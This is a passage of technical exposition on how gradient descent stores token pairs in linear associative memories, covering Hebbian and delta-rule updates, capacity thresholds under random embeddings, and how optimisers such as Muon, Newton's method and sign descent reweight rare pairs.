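Apart from the constant log N, this is a correlation loss with ū subtracted from the output embedding. The first gradient step on cross-entropy from zero weights is therefore a Hebbian step with centred outputs, and it equals the plain Hebbian step if the output embeddings average zero. With random embeddings and a large vocabulary, the average is close to zero. For data in which every input has one correct output, Cabannes and colleagues omit ū and describe the early matrix as roughly Σ_x p(x) u_y v_x^T.

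The approximation drops terms that grow with the square of the scores, and these terms are where the model's own predictions enter.

### From storing tokens to storing errors

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced a rule for learning from mistakes. Willshaw describes Widrow's Adaline, a device that sorts patterns into two classes by comparing a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. The operator adjusts the device only when its answer is wrong, shifting the threshold and the weights of the active inputs by fixed amounts in the directions that favour the right answer. The associative net has no such correction because its switches can only turn on.

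The delta rule, as the standard form of Widrow and Hoff's method is known, makes each correction proportional to the size of the error. It differs from Hebb's rule by one term:

Hebb's rule: W ← W + η u_y v_x^T

Delta rule: W ← W + η (u_y − W v_x) v_x^T

The delta rule subtracts what the matrix already returns for v_x, and is gradient descent on half the squared distance between W v_x and u_y. For cross-entropy, the corresponding update is

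W ← W + η (u_y − Σ_k p̂(k|x) u_k) v_x^T

which subtracts the average of the output embeddings weighted by the model's current probabilities. At W = 0 the delta rule and Hebb's rule make the same change, and cross-entropy differs from them only by the constant vector ū. Once W has changed, the subtracted term differs from one input to the next, and both the delta rule and cross-entropy depart from Hebb's rule.

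Suppose a single pair appears ten times in a row, with a learning rate of 0.5, orthonormal output embeddings, an input embedding of length 1, and a vocabulary of four. The score of the correct token grows as follows:

| Rule | Added by 1st presentation | Added by 10th presentation | Score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebb's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Delta rule | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.375 | 0.095 | 2.0 |

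The delta rule stops near a score of 1 because its target is u_y itself. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to y, which reaches 0.83 after ten presentations. Further presentations would keep raising the score by ever smaller amounts.

If the ten copies appeared in a single batch instead, each copy's gradient would be computed at the same zero matrix and contribute the full 0.375. Summing the gradients without averaging them would then raise the score by 3.75. Repetitions therefore count fully within one step but progressively less across steps. This is why the first write can be exactly proportional to the counts minus the baseline, for a corpus of any size.

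How soon gradient descent departs from Hebbian storage depends on the learning rate. In the four-word example, the coefficient of "the cat" is 0.275 at the first step, and a Hebbian memory with the same centring would add 0.275 again at the second. With gradient descent at η = 1, the second coefficient is 0.238, so the second write still resembles the first. At η = 10, the model overestimates "cat" after the first step, and the second coefficient is −0.064.

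Correcting errors eventually produces a better memory than Hebb's rule does. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) compares the equally weighted Hebbian sum with matrices trained on cross-entropy, using random embeddings and a different output for each input, and finds that the trained matrices store substantially more pairs. The Hebbian sum raises the correct scores by a large amount on average, but the scores vary widely and some fall below a competitor. The best matrices raise each correct score just above the level that the strongest competitors typically reach. A rule that responds to errors can move towards such a solution because it adjusts the matrix most where predictions are worst, whereas Hebb's rule keeps strengthening pairs whose correct output already scores well above its competitors.

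### Local learning and the memory of surprise

The resemblance to Hebb's rule explains why counts appear in the matrix, but it isn't evidence that backpropagation works the way the brain does. Anderson stresses that Hebbian storage is local: each connection changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins. The first write meets this condition if the output cells receive u_y and have fixed resting levels. Later writes don't meet it, because the softmax probabilities depend on the scores of all N tokens. The delta rule remains local for a single matrix, since the error at each output cell depends only on that cell's target and output.

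Deeper layers also make the comparison with Hebbian storage difficult. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for a layer's error, which multiplies the next layer's error by the transpose of the next layer's weights. To follow this formula, a connection in a brain would need information about the strengths of other connections further along. The update's outer-product form doesn't settle whether the comparison holds, because the chain rule produces that form in every linear layer. Kohonen explicitly leaves aside the role such matrices might have in neural systems, although Anderson argues for a biological interpretation.

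*Nested Learning* offers its own reading of gradient descent as memory. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output W v_x. Behrouz and colleagues call g the surprise in the output, and show that a gradient step chooses the matrix M that minimises

(M v_x)^T g + ‖M − W‖² / (2η)

The first term favours a response to v_x that points against the error, and the second keeps M close to the old matrix. The solution is the ordinary gradient step, M = W − η g v_x^T. As in *VisionHOPE*, the layer associates each input with an error, whereas in the Hebbian interpretation it associates each input with the next token. The two are nearly the same at W = 0, because the error there is g = −(u_y − ū), the negative of the correct output embedding after subtracting the average.

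Behrouz and colleagues argue that backpropagation is not Hebbian. They contrast it with linear attention, a simplified form of attention that adds the outer product of each token's value and key to a matrix. The values don't depend on that matrix, so the update follows Hebb's rule exactly. In backpropagation, the matrix helps produce the errors that it then stores. A gradient step still counts as Hebbian if we regard the error as the stored item, because the step is a plain product of error and input. If we regard the next token as the stored item, the step is a correction like the delta rule.

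The surprise reading applies to every linear layer and every training step, but it doesn't determine how large the errors will be. For the first step, token counts do. The phrase "memory of surprise" can also mislead, because W contains the running total of past errors, and the current error may be small. After the ten presentations in the example, the correct token has a score of 2.0, but its coefficient in the next error is 0.17.

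## Reading stored pairs back through nearly orthogonal embeddings

Only orthogonal embeddings avoid crosstalk entirely, and a space of a few thousand dimensions is too small for 50,000 tokens to have orthogonal embeddings. The number of random embeddings can far exceed the dimension d, but every score then includes some crosstalk, which limits how many pairs one matrix can store.

### Why random vectors barely overlap

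Suppose each entry of an embedding is an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of the vector is the sum of d squares, each of which averages 1/d, so it averages 1. The individual squares vary a lot, but their variations largely cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is √(2/d), which is 0.125 for d = 128 and 0.022 for d = 4,096. The length is therefore typically within about 6% of 1 in the first case and about 1% in the second. Mathematicians use the term concentration for this tendency of a sum of many small independent parts to stay close to its average.

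The inner product of two different embeddings is a sum of d products. Each product is as likely to be negative as positive and has variance 1/d², so the sum has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its typical size is 1/√d, or 0.088 for d = 128 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. As Bietti and colleagues note, the inner product is also close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, so we can estimate the largest inner product among many pairs. It is about 0.3 among the 2,080 pairs that 65 embeddings form at d = 128, and only about 0.1 among the 1.25 billion pairs that 50,000 embeddings form at d = 4,096.

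### New embeddings from a random matrix

Multiplying an embedding v by a random matrix R, whose entries also have variance 1/d, gives a vector with the same properties. Each entry of Rv is the inner product of v with one row of R, and this inner product is Gaussian with variance about 1/d. The rows are independent, so the entries are too, and Rv has length near 1.

The overlap between the new vector and the old one is v^T R v. Like a pair's score under the initial matrix W_0, this is a sum of d² random terms, and its typical size is 1/√d. A token's new embedding therefore overlaps with its old one about as little as the embeddings of two unrelated tokens do.

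Bietti and colleagues call Rv a remapped embedding. In their two-layer transformer, the first attention layer copies the previous token into the current position in remapped form. The vector at that position can then hold the same letter as both the current and the previous token while keeping the two roles distinct. By the same calculation, random weights make every attention score close to zero, so attention starts out nearly uniform.

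Remapping adds a little noise. The inner product of Rv and Rv′ equals that of v and v′ plus a new random term of about 1/√d, so two remapped embeddings typically overlap by √(2/d) instead of 1/√d. At d = 128, that is 0.125 instead of 0.088. All of this requires R to be independent of the embeddings, which training doesn't guarantee.

### The parts of a wrong score

Now store N pairs with equal coefficients. Each input token has its own output token, and we number them so that input i belongs with output i:

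W = Σ_k u_k v_k^T

This is the equally weighted Hebbian sum. When all N pairs are equally frequent, the first write has the same form up to a positive factor, because the baseline then changes each score by only about 1/d. Unequal frequencies change the crosstalk, so they need a separate calculation.

When we present input i, the correct output gets the score

s_ii = |u_i|² |v_i|² + Σ_{k≠i} (u_i·u_k)(v_k·v_i)

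where the dots are inner products. The first term is close to 1, and the sum is crosstalk. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, split the score of a wrong output j into three parts:

s_ji = (u_j·u_i) |v_i|² + |u_j|² (v_j·v_i) + Σ_{k≠i,j} (u_j·u_k)(v_k·v_i)

Suppose the pairs are countries and their capitals, and we present France. Tokyo's score comes partly from the overlap between its output embedding and that of Paris, the city stored with France, and partly from the overlap between the input embeddings of Japan and France. Every other stored pair adds a small amount. Kenya and Nairobi, for example, contribute the overlap between Tokyo and Nairobi times the overlap between Kenya and France.

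The two single overlaps are each about 1/√d in size. Each term in the sum is a product of two overlaps, so it is only about 1/d, but there are N − 2 such terms. As their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is about √N/d. It is larger than either single overlap once N exceeds d:

| d | N | Overlap of outputs | Overlap of inputs | Sum over other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 65 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.063 |
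| 128 | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.247 |
| 4,096 | 50,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.055 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.244 |

All these numbers are well below 1, the typical score of the correct output. But recovering the pair requires the correct output to score higher than the largest of the N − 1 random scores of the wrong outputs. A standard Gaussian number exceeds z with probability roughly exp(−z²/2), so among N such numbers we expect about N exp(−z²/2) above z. This count falls to 1 at z = √(2 log N), so the largest number is roughly √(2 log N). This value grows very slowly with N, from 3.7 for a thousand numbers to 5.3 for a million.

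For 1,000 pairs at d = 128, the three parts together give wrong scores a standard deviation of 0.28. The largest of 999 Gaussian numbers is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero (the formula's 3.7 is too high at this size), so the largest wrong score is typically about 0.9. The correct score varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.30, because of crosstalk and variation in the embeddings' lengths. The matrix therefore retrieves the wrong output for somewhat more than a third of the inputs.

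### From d pairs to nearly d²

With exactly orthogonal embeddings, such as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, a matrix can store at most d pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random embeddings of length 1, the Hebbian sum recovers all N pairs with high probability if d² exceeds N times some power of log N. Since W has d² entries, the number of pairs it can store is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. They also trained matrices on cross-entropy with increasing values of N and recorded the largest N that still gave 99% accuracy. The required d² grew in proportion to N log N.

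The random signs of the crosstalk make this possible. If all the terms had the same sign, they would add up to about N/d, which reaches 1 when N = d. With random signs the total is √N/d, which reaches 1 only when N = d². Fitting the embeddings into d dimensions is a much weaker constraint, because the number of vectors that fit with all overlaps below a fixed level grows exponentially with d.

The theorem requires a different output for each input. Nichani and colleagues point out that the capacity may otherwise be as low as d. Suppose N inputs share M outputs evenly. Each wrong output then belongs to N/M stored inputs instead of one, and their overlaps with the presented input add up to about √(N/(Md)). This sum reaches 1 at N = Md, so with only a few outputs the matrix can store a small multiple of d pairs. The one-to-one case is more favourable than ordinary text, where many different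 words precede "the".

### The limit of the Hebbian sum

The results from 2026 replace "some power of log N" with exact constants. They use the load, defined as

load = N log N / d²

and describe what happens as N and d grow while the load stays fixed. In that limit the two single overlaps are negligible. Every wrong score is then approximately a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = √N/d, and every correct score is approximately Gaussian with mean 1 and the same standard deviation.

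The Hebbian sum recovers every pair if even the weakest correct score beats the strongest wrong score for the same input. Among N correct scores, the weakest is about 1 − σ√(2 log N). The strongest of the N − 1 wrong scores for that input is about σ√(2 log N). The requirement is therefore

1 − σ√(2 log N) > σ√(2 log N)

or 1 > 2σ√(2 log N). Squaring both sides and substituting σ² = N/d² gives 1 > 8 N log N / d², which means a load below 1/8.

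The highest wrong score among all N² scores is larger, at about 2σ√(log N). It doesn't set the limit, because it belongs to a single input. That input's correct score is most likely near 1, so it is read back correctly up to a load of 1/4.

Barnfield and colleagues reach the same figure by looking at one comparison at a time. The difference between a correct and a wrong score has mean 1 and variance 2σ², so it is negative with probability about exp(−d²/(4N)). With about N² comparisons, the expected number of failures is about N² exp(−d²/(4N)), which goes to zero when d² is more than 8 N log N. They turn this into a proof that the Hebbian sum recovers all pairs below a load of 1/8, and state that the constant can't be improved for this matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues treat all the scores as independent Gaussian numbers and derive both success below 1/8 and failure above it. Their simulations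 fit this threshold.

A load of 1/8 corresponds to about 350 pairs at d = 128 and about 174,000 at d = 4,096. At d = 128 the single overlaps still matter, because the two together have a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with 0.146 for the sum over other pairs. The limit is therefore only a rough guide at that size.

Just above the threshold, only a few pairs fail. For a typical input, the correct score is near 1 and the highest wrong score is about σ√(2 log N), so the correct output has the highest score up to a load of 1/2. For example, with 50,000 pairs at d = 1,471, the load is 1/4 and the Hebbian sum still recovers 98–99% of pairs.

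### How the best matrix stores more

The best matrices reach a load of 1/2 before typical inputs start to fail, and no matrix can exceed this limit. Barnfield and colleagues and Giorlandino and colleagues independently conjectured this value, and Barnfield and colleagues then proved it. At d = 4,096, it corresponds to about 628,000 pairs, 3.6 times the number for the Hebbian sum. The ratio is less than 4 because log N also grows.

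The best matrix can carry a higher load than the Hebbian sum because its correct scores vary much less near its limit. If we rescale W so that wrong scores have a standard deviation of 1, the strongest wrong score for an input is about √(2 log N) with either matrix. The Hebbian sum's correct scores also have a standard deviation of 1, so their average has to be twice √(2 log N) to keep the weakest of them above that level. For the best matrix near its limit, an average just above √(2 log N) is enough. The average of the correct scores on this scale is √(log N / load), so halving the required average allows four times the load.

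Giorlandino and colleagues see this pattern in matrices trained on cross-entropy at d = 150. Training leaves the distribution of wrong scores close to Gaussian and moves the correct scores into its upper tail. The correct scores form a narrow group at loads below the limit and spread out markedly above it.

To prove that a load just below 1/2 is achievable, Barnfield and colleagues construct a matrix from a Hebbian sum and a correction. They divide the d coordinates of every embedding into a large block and a small one, and store all N pairs in the large block as a Hebbian sum. They compute each input's margin, the difference between its correct score and its strongest wrong score, and select the inputs whose margin is too low. They store only these inputs' pairs again in the small block, each with a coefficient that makes up the shortfall. Few pairs need correcting, so the corrections cause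 little crosstalk among themselves. Since the two blocks have independent random entries, the errors in one don't affect the other.

This construction is a proof technique and wouldn't work well as a practical method. The small block has d/(log N)^(1/8) coordinates, which is a negligible share of d only when N is astronomically large. With 50,000 pairs, it would take up 74% of the coordinates. But gradient descent on cross-entropy does something similar, because it also gives extra weight to pairs that are hard to read. Barnfield and colleagues also show that if some matrix can recover all the pairs, the matrix that minimises cross-entropy with a weak enough penalty on large weights also recovers them all.

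For the upper limit, they write each comparison as an inequality,

(u_i − u_j)^T W v_i > 0

for every input i and wrong output j. Each inequality involves one fixed matrix, (u_i − u_j) v_i^T. Suppose that some positive multiples of these matrices add up to the zero matrix. The same multiples of the left-hand sides then add up to zero for every W, but if W recovered all the pairs, the total would have to be positive. No such W can exist. Above a load of 1/2, Barnfield and colleagues prove that a combination of this kind exists with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

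Giorlandino and colleagues start from a simpler problem in which every input has its own separate set of N candidate outputs. A random W gets one input right with probability 1/N, and all N of them with probability N^(−N), or exp(−N log N). W has d² adjustable entries to overcome these odds, so the limit should occur where N log N is a fixed multiple of d². A calculation with methods from statistical physics gives a multiple of 1/2, which Giorlandino and colleagues later proved for this simpler problem. In their simulations, the accuracy curves for separate and shared outputs are almost indistinguishable.

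Their analysis also covers matrices of limited rank, which arise when a transformer multiplies two matrices with a narrower layer between them, as in an attention head. The limiting load is 0.46 for rank d/2 and 0.31 for rank d/4, so halving the rank from d to d/2 lowers the capacity by only about 8%. The limit is proportional to the sum of squared singular values (the strengths with which the matrix acts along its different directions) after removing the weakest directions, and the weaker half contributes little to this sum. For shared outputs, they prove that these loads are achievable, but whether a matrix of limited rank could exceed them is still open.

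All these thresholds assume Gaussian embeddings with independent entries. Giorlandino and colleagues show that correlations between the entries don't change the capacity of the best full-rank matrix as long as the embeddings still vary in every direction, because W can undo the correlations. The plain Hebbian sum doesn't undo them. Learned embeddings can also depart from these assumptions in other ways.

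### Finite sizes and loads above the limit

Trained matrices of practical size store more than they would at the limit of 1/2. One reason is that √(2 log N) overestimates the largest of N Gaussian numbers, and the relative error shrinks only about as fast as 1/log N. For ten values of d between 24 and 512, Giorlandino and colleagues measured the most pairs that training could store without errors. The critical load falls slowly as d increases, and extrapolating from the larger values of d to infinite d gives 0.50 ± 0.01.

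Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula for the dimension that N pairs require:

d² ≈ N (2 log N − 3 log log N)

They obtain it from a simplified model that replaces the N² matrices u_j v_i^T with independent random vectors. In their simulations at seven dimensions, the fitted coefficient of log log N is −2.97. If we ignore smaller terms, which the conjecture does not specify, the critical load is 0.86 for a thousand pairs, 0.70 for a million and 0.61 for a trillion. So 1/2 underestimates what the best matrix can store for any realistic vocabulary.

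When a matrix holds too many pairs, the correct outputs no longer rank first but usually stay near the top. Using the Gaussian approximation from Barnfield and colleagues, we calculate that the Hebbian sum ranks the correct output above 98.7% of the wrong ones on average when N = d²/10, and above 76% when N = d². Such a ranking can be useful if later layers refine the choice.

Training can also aim directly for a good ranking. Barnfield and colleagues study a loss that compares each correct score with the average of its strongest competitors, rather than with the single strongest. If these competitors are the top tenth of the vocabulary, their formula gives a capacity of about 0.25 d² pairs, or about 4,000 at d = 128. Up to that capacity, the fraction of inputs whose correct output falls outside the top tenth goes to zero as d grows. By the Gaussian approximation, the Hebbian sum with the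 same number of pairs ranks the correct output in the top tenth for only about 76% of inputs.

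## Counting the pairs one step makes readable when token frequencies are unequal

These capacities apply to matrices that store every pair with the same coefficient, or whose coefficients training has had time to adjust. In the first write, the coefficients instead follow the token frequencies, which vary enormously in text, so crosstalk from a few common pairs can hide the score of a rare one.

### Crosstalk from the commonest pairs

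Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(-a). In text, a is close to 1 (Zipf's law). Kim and colleagues study the case a > 1, with Gaussian embeddings and a different output for each input. We write p_i for the frequency of the i-th most common pair. With a = 1.5 and a large vocabulary, the most common pair fills 38% of positions, the second 14% and the sixteenth 0.6%.

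Without the small baseline and the learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking, the first write from W = 0 is Σ_i p_i u_i v_i^T. When we present input i, the correct output scores about p_i, and a wrong output j scores

s_ji ≈ p_j (v_j·v_i) + p_i (u_j·u_i) + Σ_{k≠i,j} p_k (u_j·u_k)(v_k·v_i)

These are the three parts from the equal-coefficient case, now weighted by frequency. The second is about p_i/√d, far below the correct score. The third is about p_1/d, because a few common pairs dominate the sum. The first is about p_j/√d, which is largest when j is the most common output. If Japan and Tokyo are the most common pair and the input is Kenya, Tokyo's score is the frequency of Japan times the overlap between Japan and Kenya. This can easily exceed Nairobi's score, which is only the frequency of Kenya.

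The matrix therefore recovers pair i if

p_i > p_1/√d

Since p_i = p_1 i^(-a), the condition is i^(-a) > d^(-1/2), or

i < d^(1/(2a))

For d = 4,096 and a = 1.5, one gradient step on unlimited data makes about 16 pairs readable, since the limit is the cube root of 4,096.

Kim and colleagues prove this threshold up to logarithmic factors. Every pair with a frequency well above √(log d / d) is readable, because with high probability no overlap between two embeddings is much larger than that. A pair far below the threshold is readable only if its input embedding has no positive overlap with any of the most common inputs, and the chance of avoiding a positive overlap with some multiple of log d of them shrinks like a power of 1/d.

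The limit is gradual at realistic sizes. If we treat the overlaps as independent Gaussian numbers, the probability of getting the highest score in the example is about 84% for the sixteenth pair, about 30% for the fiftieth, and at most 6% for the hundredth. The probabilities for all pairs add up to roughly 40 recovered pairs, so the formula predicts how the count grows with d better than it predicts the count itself.

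The 16 most common pairs fill about 81% of positions, so one step can already give correct predictions for most of the data. But the equally weighted Hebbian sum recovers about 174,000 pairs at the same d, roughly 10,000 times as many. Both matrices have the same number of entries and are sums of the same outer products with different coefficients, so the frequency weighting is why the first step recovers fewer pairs. With orthogonal embeddings, as in the four-word example, the weighting doesn't reduce the number of pairs recovered.

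To test the formula, Kim and colleagues simulated one step on the exact average loss with N = 100,000 pairs for a range of values of d and a, 16 times each. For each a, they fitted a power of d to the average number of recovered pairs, then fitted c_1 + c_2/a to the resulting exponents. The theory predicts c_1 = 0 and c_2 = 1/2, and the fitted exponents agree with it. The theorem doesn't cover Zipf's law itself (a = 1), but the same comparison of scores gives a limit of √d in that case, or 64 pairs at d = 4,096.

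### Small batches

A batch of B examples contains pair i about B p_i times. This expected count falls below 1 near i = B^(1/a), and rarer pairs are usually absent from the batch, so their coefficients are zero. The number of pairs that one step recovers is therefore about

min(d^(1/(2a)), B^(1/a))

The two limits are equal at B = √d, which Kim and colleagues call the critical batch size. Increasing the batch beyond this size doesn't make more pairs readable. For d = 4,096 and a = 1.5, a batch of 8 makes about 4 pairs readable, a batch of 27 makes 9 readable, and a batch of 64 reaches the maximum of 16. A batch of 1,000 contains about 100 different pairs, but crosstalk still makes most of them unreadable.

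The critical batch is this small because a plain gradient step couldn't make rarer pairs readable even if the batch contained them.

### How Muon evens out the coefficients

An optimiser can change the weighting before it adds the gradient to W. Muon does this by replacing all of the gradient's singular values with approximately 1. These values are the coefficients in the singular value decomposition, which expresses any d-by-d matrix as a weighted sum of d outer products of unit vectors, where the left vectors are mutually orthogonal and so are the right vectors. Practical versions approximate the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication instead of computing the decomposition.

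When the embeddings are orthonormal and we ignore the baseline, each term in the gradient's singular value decomposition is a stored pair, and its singular value is the pair's frequency. Muon sets all the singular values to 1. If the gradient contains (France, Paris) with singular value 3 and (Japan, Tokyo) with singular value 1, Muon's update stores both pairs equally.

There are many more pairs than dimensions, so the d singular directions can't each correspond to a single pair. The most common pairs take up the strongest directions, but the d/2 most common pairs can fill at most half of the directions. Only rarer pairs contribute to the rest. At least half of the singular values are therefore no larger than about d^(-a), which is roughly the frequency of the d-th pair. Muon multiplies these weak directions by about d^a. A rare pair's outer product is spread over all the directions, most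 of which are weak, so its score also grows from p_i to about p_i d^a, until it levels off near 1.

The strongest directions receive no such boost. Common pairs now have coefficients of about 1 at most, and their crosstalk is about 1/√d. Pair i is readable if

p_i d^a > 1/√d

which, with p_i proportional to i^(-a), gives i < d^(1+1/(2a)). For d = 4,096 and a = 1.5, the limit is about 65,000 pairs. At this limit a pair is about 17 million times rarer than the commonest one, but after amplification by 4,096^1.5, or about 262,000, its score is 1/64, the same size as the crosstalk.

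The limit is exactly d times that of plain gradient descent, whatever the exponent. For d = 4,096, and ignoring logarithms and constant factors, the two compare as follows:

| a | Pairs, plain step | Pairs, Muon | Critical batch, plain step | Critical batch, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 44 | 180,000 | 64 | 600,000 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 65,000 | 64 | 17 million |
| 2 | 8 | 33,000 | 64 | 1.1 billion |

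A steeper power law reduces the number of readable pairs for both methods, but Muon always makes more than d pairs readable, where d is the maximum for orthogonal embeddings. Kim and colleagues also bound the loss after one step. For a = 1.5 and d = 4,096, again ignoring logarithms and constants, the loss is at least 0.25 after a plain step and at most 0.004 after a Muon step.

The logarithms matter more for Muon than for plain gradient descent. The number of pairs in the theorem contains the factor (log d)^(-2-5/a), which is about 1/80,000 for this d and a, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. It also requires a vocabulary of at least about d^(2a+2) tokens, or 10^18 in the example. This is because the small baseline in the gradient has to stay small after amplification, and the average output embedding shrinks only as the vocabulary grows. The correlation loss has no baseline,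 so it doesn't need this condition. In simulations with only 100,000 pairs and exactly equal singular values, the number of recovered pairs grew with d at the predicted rate, which is better evidence for practical sizes than the theorem.

Replacing Muon's function of the singular values with another probably wouldn't help. Kim and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that any rule that boosts weak directions by a larger factor than strong ones raises a rare pair's score by at most about d^a. The average size of the weak singular values sets this limit, and Muon already reaches it.

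### Newton's method and uneven embeddings

Newton's method is a useful comparison because it uses the curvature of the loss, meaning the rate at which the gradient itself changes. When W = 0, the model gives every input the same uniform probabilities, and this makes the curvature simple. Changing W by a small matrix Δ changes the gradient by

Σ_u Δ M_v

where Σ_u is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings and M_v = Σ_i p_i v_i v_i^T is a frequency-weighted sum over the inputs. The Newton step undoes both factors. With G for the negative gradient, it adds a multiple of

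Σ_u^(-1) G M_v^(-1)

to W. If the input embeddings are orthonormal, multiplying by M_v^(-1) divides each pair's coefficient by its frequency p_i. Muon's update is G (G^T G)^(-1/2), which looks different but does nearly the same thing. When the output embeddings barely overlap, G^T G is roughly Σ_i p_i² v_i v_i^T, and the inverse square root again divides by p_i. Kim and colleagues prove that both methods recover the same number of pairs in their setting, up to logarithmic factors, although Muon uses only the gradient.

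The equivalence depends on the embeddings having about the same variance in every direction. If the output embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, Muon still changes W equally in every direction, but the model multiplies the result by the output embeddings to compute a score, so a few strong directions dominate again. In the Newton step, Σ_u^(-1) compensates for the uneven variance, so the scores are exactly what they would be for even embeddings. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Muon's disadvantage relative to Newton's method grew as the output embeddings became more uneven.

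The problem comes from the update rather than the matrix's capacity, since the capacity result of Giorlandino and colleagues for the best matrix also covers uneven embeddings. The Newton step computes the necessary change of coordinates from the curvature, whereas Muon uses only the information about the embeddings that is in the gradient.

### Why Muon needs large batches

Muon can only amplify pairs that are in the batch. To write 65,000 readable pairs in one step when a = 1.5, it needs a batch of d^(a+1/2) examples, about 17 million at d = 4,096. With the 131,000 positions per batch that Bietti and colleagues use, the formula gives about 2,600 pairs for Muon and still 16 for plain gradient descent. At a batch size of 64, it gives the same number for both methods. The simulations by Kim and colleagues with a = 1.5 show this pattern. Up to a batch size of about 100, the number of different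 pairs in the batch limits both methods. Beyond that, plain gradient descent levels off, while Muon keeps improving.

The prediction matched the results less well in a transformer. Kim and colleagues trained two-layer models to recall the token that had followed a given trigger token earlier in the sequence. Muon was the most accurate method, but it approached perfect accuracy at a *smaller* batch size than plain gradient descent or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and the optimiser settings, which probably keep the number of different pairs in a batch from being the main constraint.

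*When and How Does Muon Precondition?*, from October 2026, looks more closely at gradient noise, starting with noise that is equally strong in every entry of the gradient and unrelated to the data. If this noise is much larger than the gradient, Muon's average update is the gradient times a constant. Plain gradient descent with a different learning rate would make the same average update, so the coefficients go back to being proportional to frequency. This happens because the noise fills all the singular directions about equally, so Muon can no longer single out the ones that are weak because their pairs are rare.

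Noise from sampling pairs has a different structure, and the paper finds the exact batch size at which it stops favouring the common pair in the case of two pairs with orthonormal embeddings. Let p_min be the frequency of the rarer pair. A batch consists entirely of the common pair with probability (1 − p_min)^B, and without momentum such a batch leaves the rare pair's margin unchanged. Once the common pair is well ahead, any batch that contains the rare pair helps it catch up. The two margins therefore grow at the same rate in the long run if fewer than half of all batches lack the rare pair, or

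B > log 2 / (−log(1 − p_min)) ≈ 0.69/p_min

If the rare pair has a frequency of 5%, a batch size of 14 is enough. At 0.1%, the batch size must be about 700. At 5% with a batch size of 1, the common pair's margin grows 19 times as fast as the rare pair's, which is the full ratio of their frequencies.

With more pairs, the growth rate of pair j depends mainly on B p_j, the expected number of times it occurs in a batch. In simulations, the growth rates of pairs with very different frequencies fell close to a single curve when plotted against B p_j. This curve roughly followed 1 − exp(−B p_j), the probability that the pair occurs at least once in a batch. A pair expected 0.1 times per batch therefore grows at about 10% of the full rate, and one expected three times at about 95%. The same Muon run can learn moderately common pairs at about the same rate and very rare ones in proportion to their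 frequency.

Momentum reduces the need for large batches later on because it averages over earlier gradients. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 reduces the random variation in pair frequencies as much as a batch 19 times larger would. Momentum doesn't help with the first write because there are no earlier gradients to average.

### Adam and sign descent with one entry per pair

Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size. At the first step, this estimate comes from the current gradient alone, so each entry is divided by its own size and only its sign remains. Adam's first step is therefore almost exactly sign descent, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount. Theorists often use sign descent as a simplified model of Adam's later steps too.

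One-hot embeddings are vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With these embeddings, each entry of W belongs to exactly one pair, and taking the sign of each gradient entry removes the frequency weighting. In the four-word example, each input has exactly one positive coefficient, for its most common continuation. A sign step of size 1 raises that continuation's probability to 0.71 for all four inputs, whereas the plain gradient step gave probabilities between 0.36 and 0.93.

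But taking signs also removes information that the model needs, because one sign step in one-hot coordinates records only which pairs are more common than chance. In a large vocabulary, almost every continuation that occurs has a positive coefficient, so "cat", "sat" and "on" would all get the same score after "the", although "cat" follows it eight times as often as either of the others.

Treating the entries equally can still be a large advantage over many steps. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, study a model that predicts each token from the previous one, with one-hot vectors and a squared-error loss. With a learning rate of 1/p_1, each gradient step multiplies the error for input i by 1 − p_i/p_1, where p_i is the frequency of the i-th most common token. Under Zipf's law p_i/p_1 is 1/i, so the thousandth most common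 input needs about 1,000 steps to reduce its error by a factor of 2.7.

Under Zipf's law with a vocabulary of N tokens, gradient descent needs about N^(1−ε) steps to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value, while sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs about √N. For N = 32,000 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, gradient descent needs about 19,000 steps and sign descent about 180. Kunstner and Bach found that both methods came close to their predictions on real web text with a vocabulary of this size.

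Sign descent has no advantage over gradient descent when the exponent is above 1. Most of the loss then comes from a few common tokens, just as 16 pairs filled 81% of the positions at a = 1.5. The number of steps gradient descent needs doesn't depend on the vocabulary size in this case, and sign descent scales worse.

### Why normalising entries doesn't reweight the pairs

When the embeddings are dense, every pair contributes to every entry of W. The entry in row r and column c of the gradient is Σ_i p_i (u_i)_r (v_i)_c, and its sign depends mostly on the most common pairs. Dividing each entry by its own size scales different parts of a pair's outer product by different factors, so the result is generally no longer a multiple of that outer product.

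A small example shows how badly this can go. Paris and Tokyo keep the output embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the input embeddings are now (0.8, 0.6) for France and (−0.6, 0.8) for Japan, which are also orthogonal. With coefficients of 3 and 1 and no baseline, the negative gradient is

G = [ 0.96  1.72 ; 2.28  0.96 ]

All four entries are positive, so a sign step of size 1 writes a matrix full of ones. The scores after each method are:

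| Update | Paris after France | Tokyo after France | Paris after Japan | Tokyo after Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Muon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign descent | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

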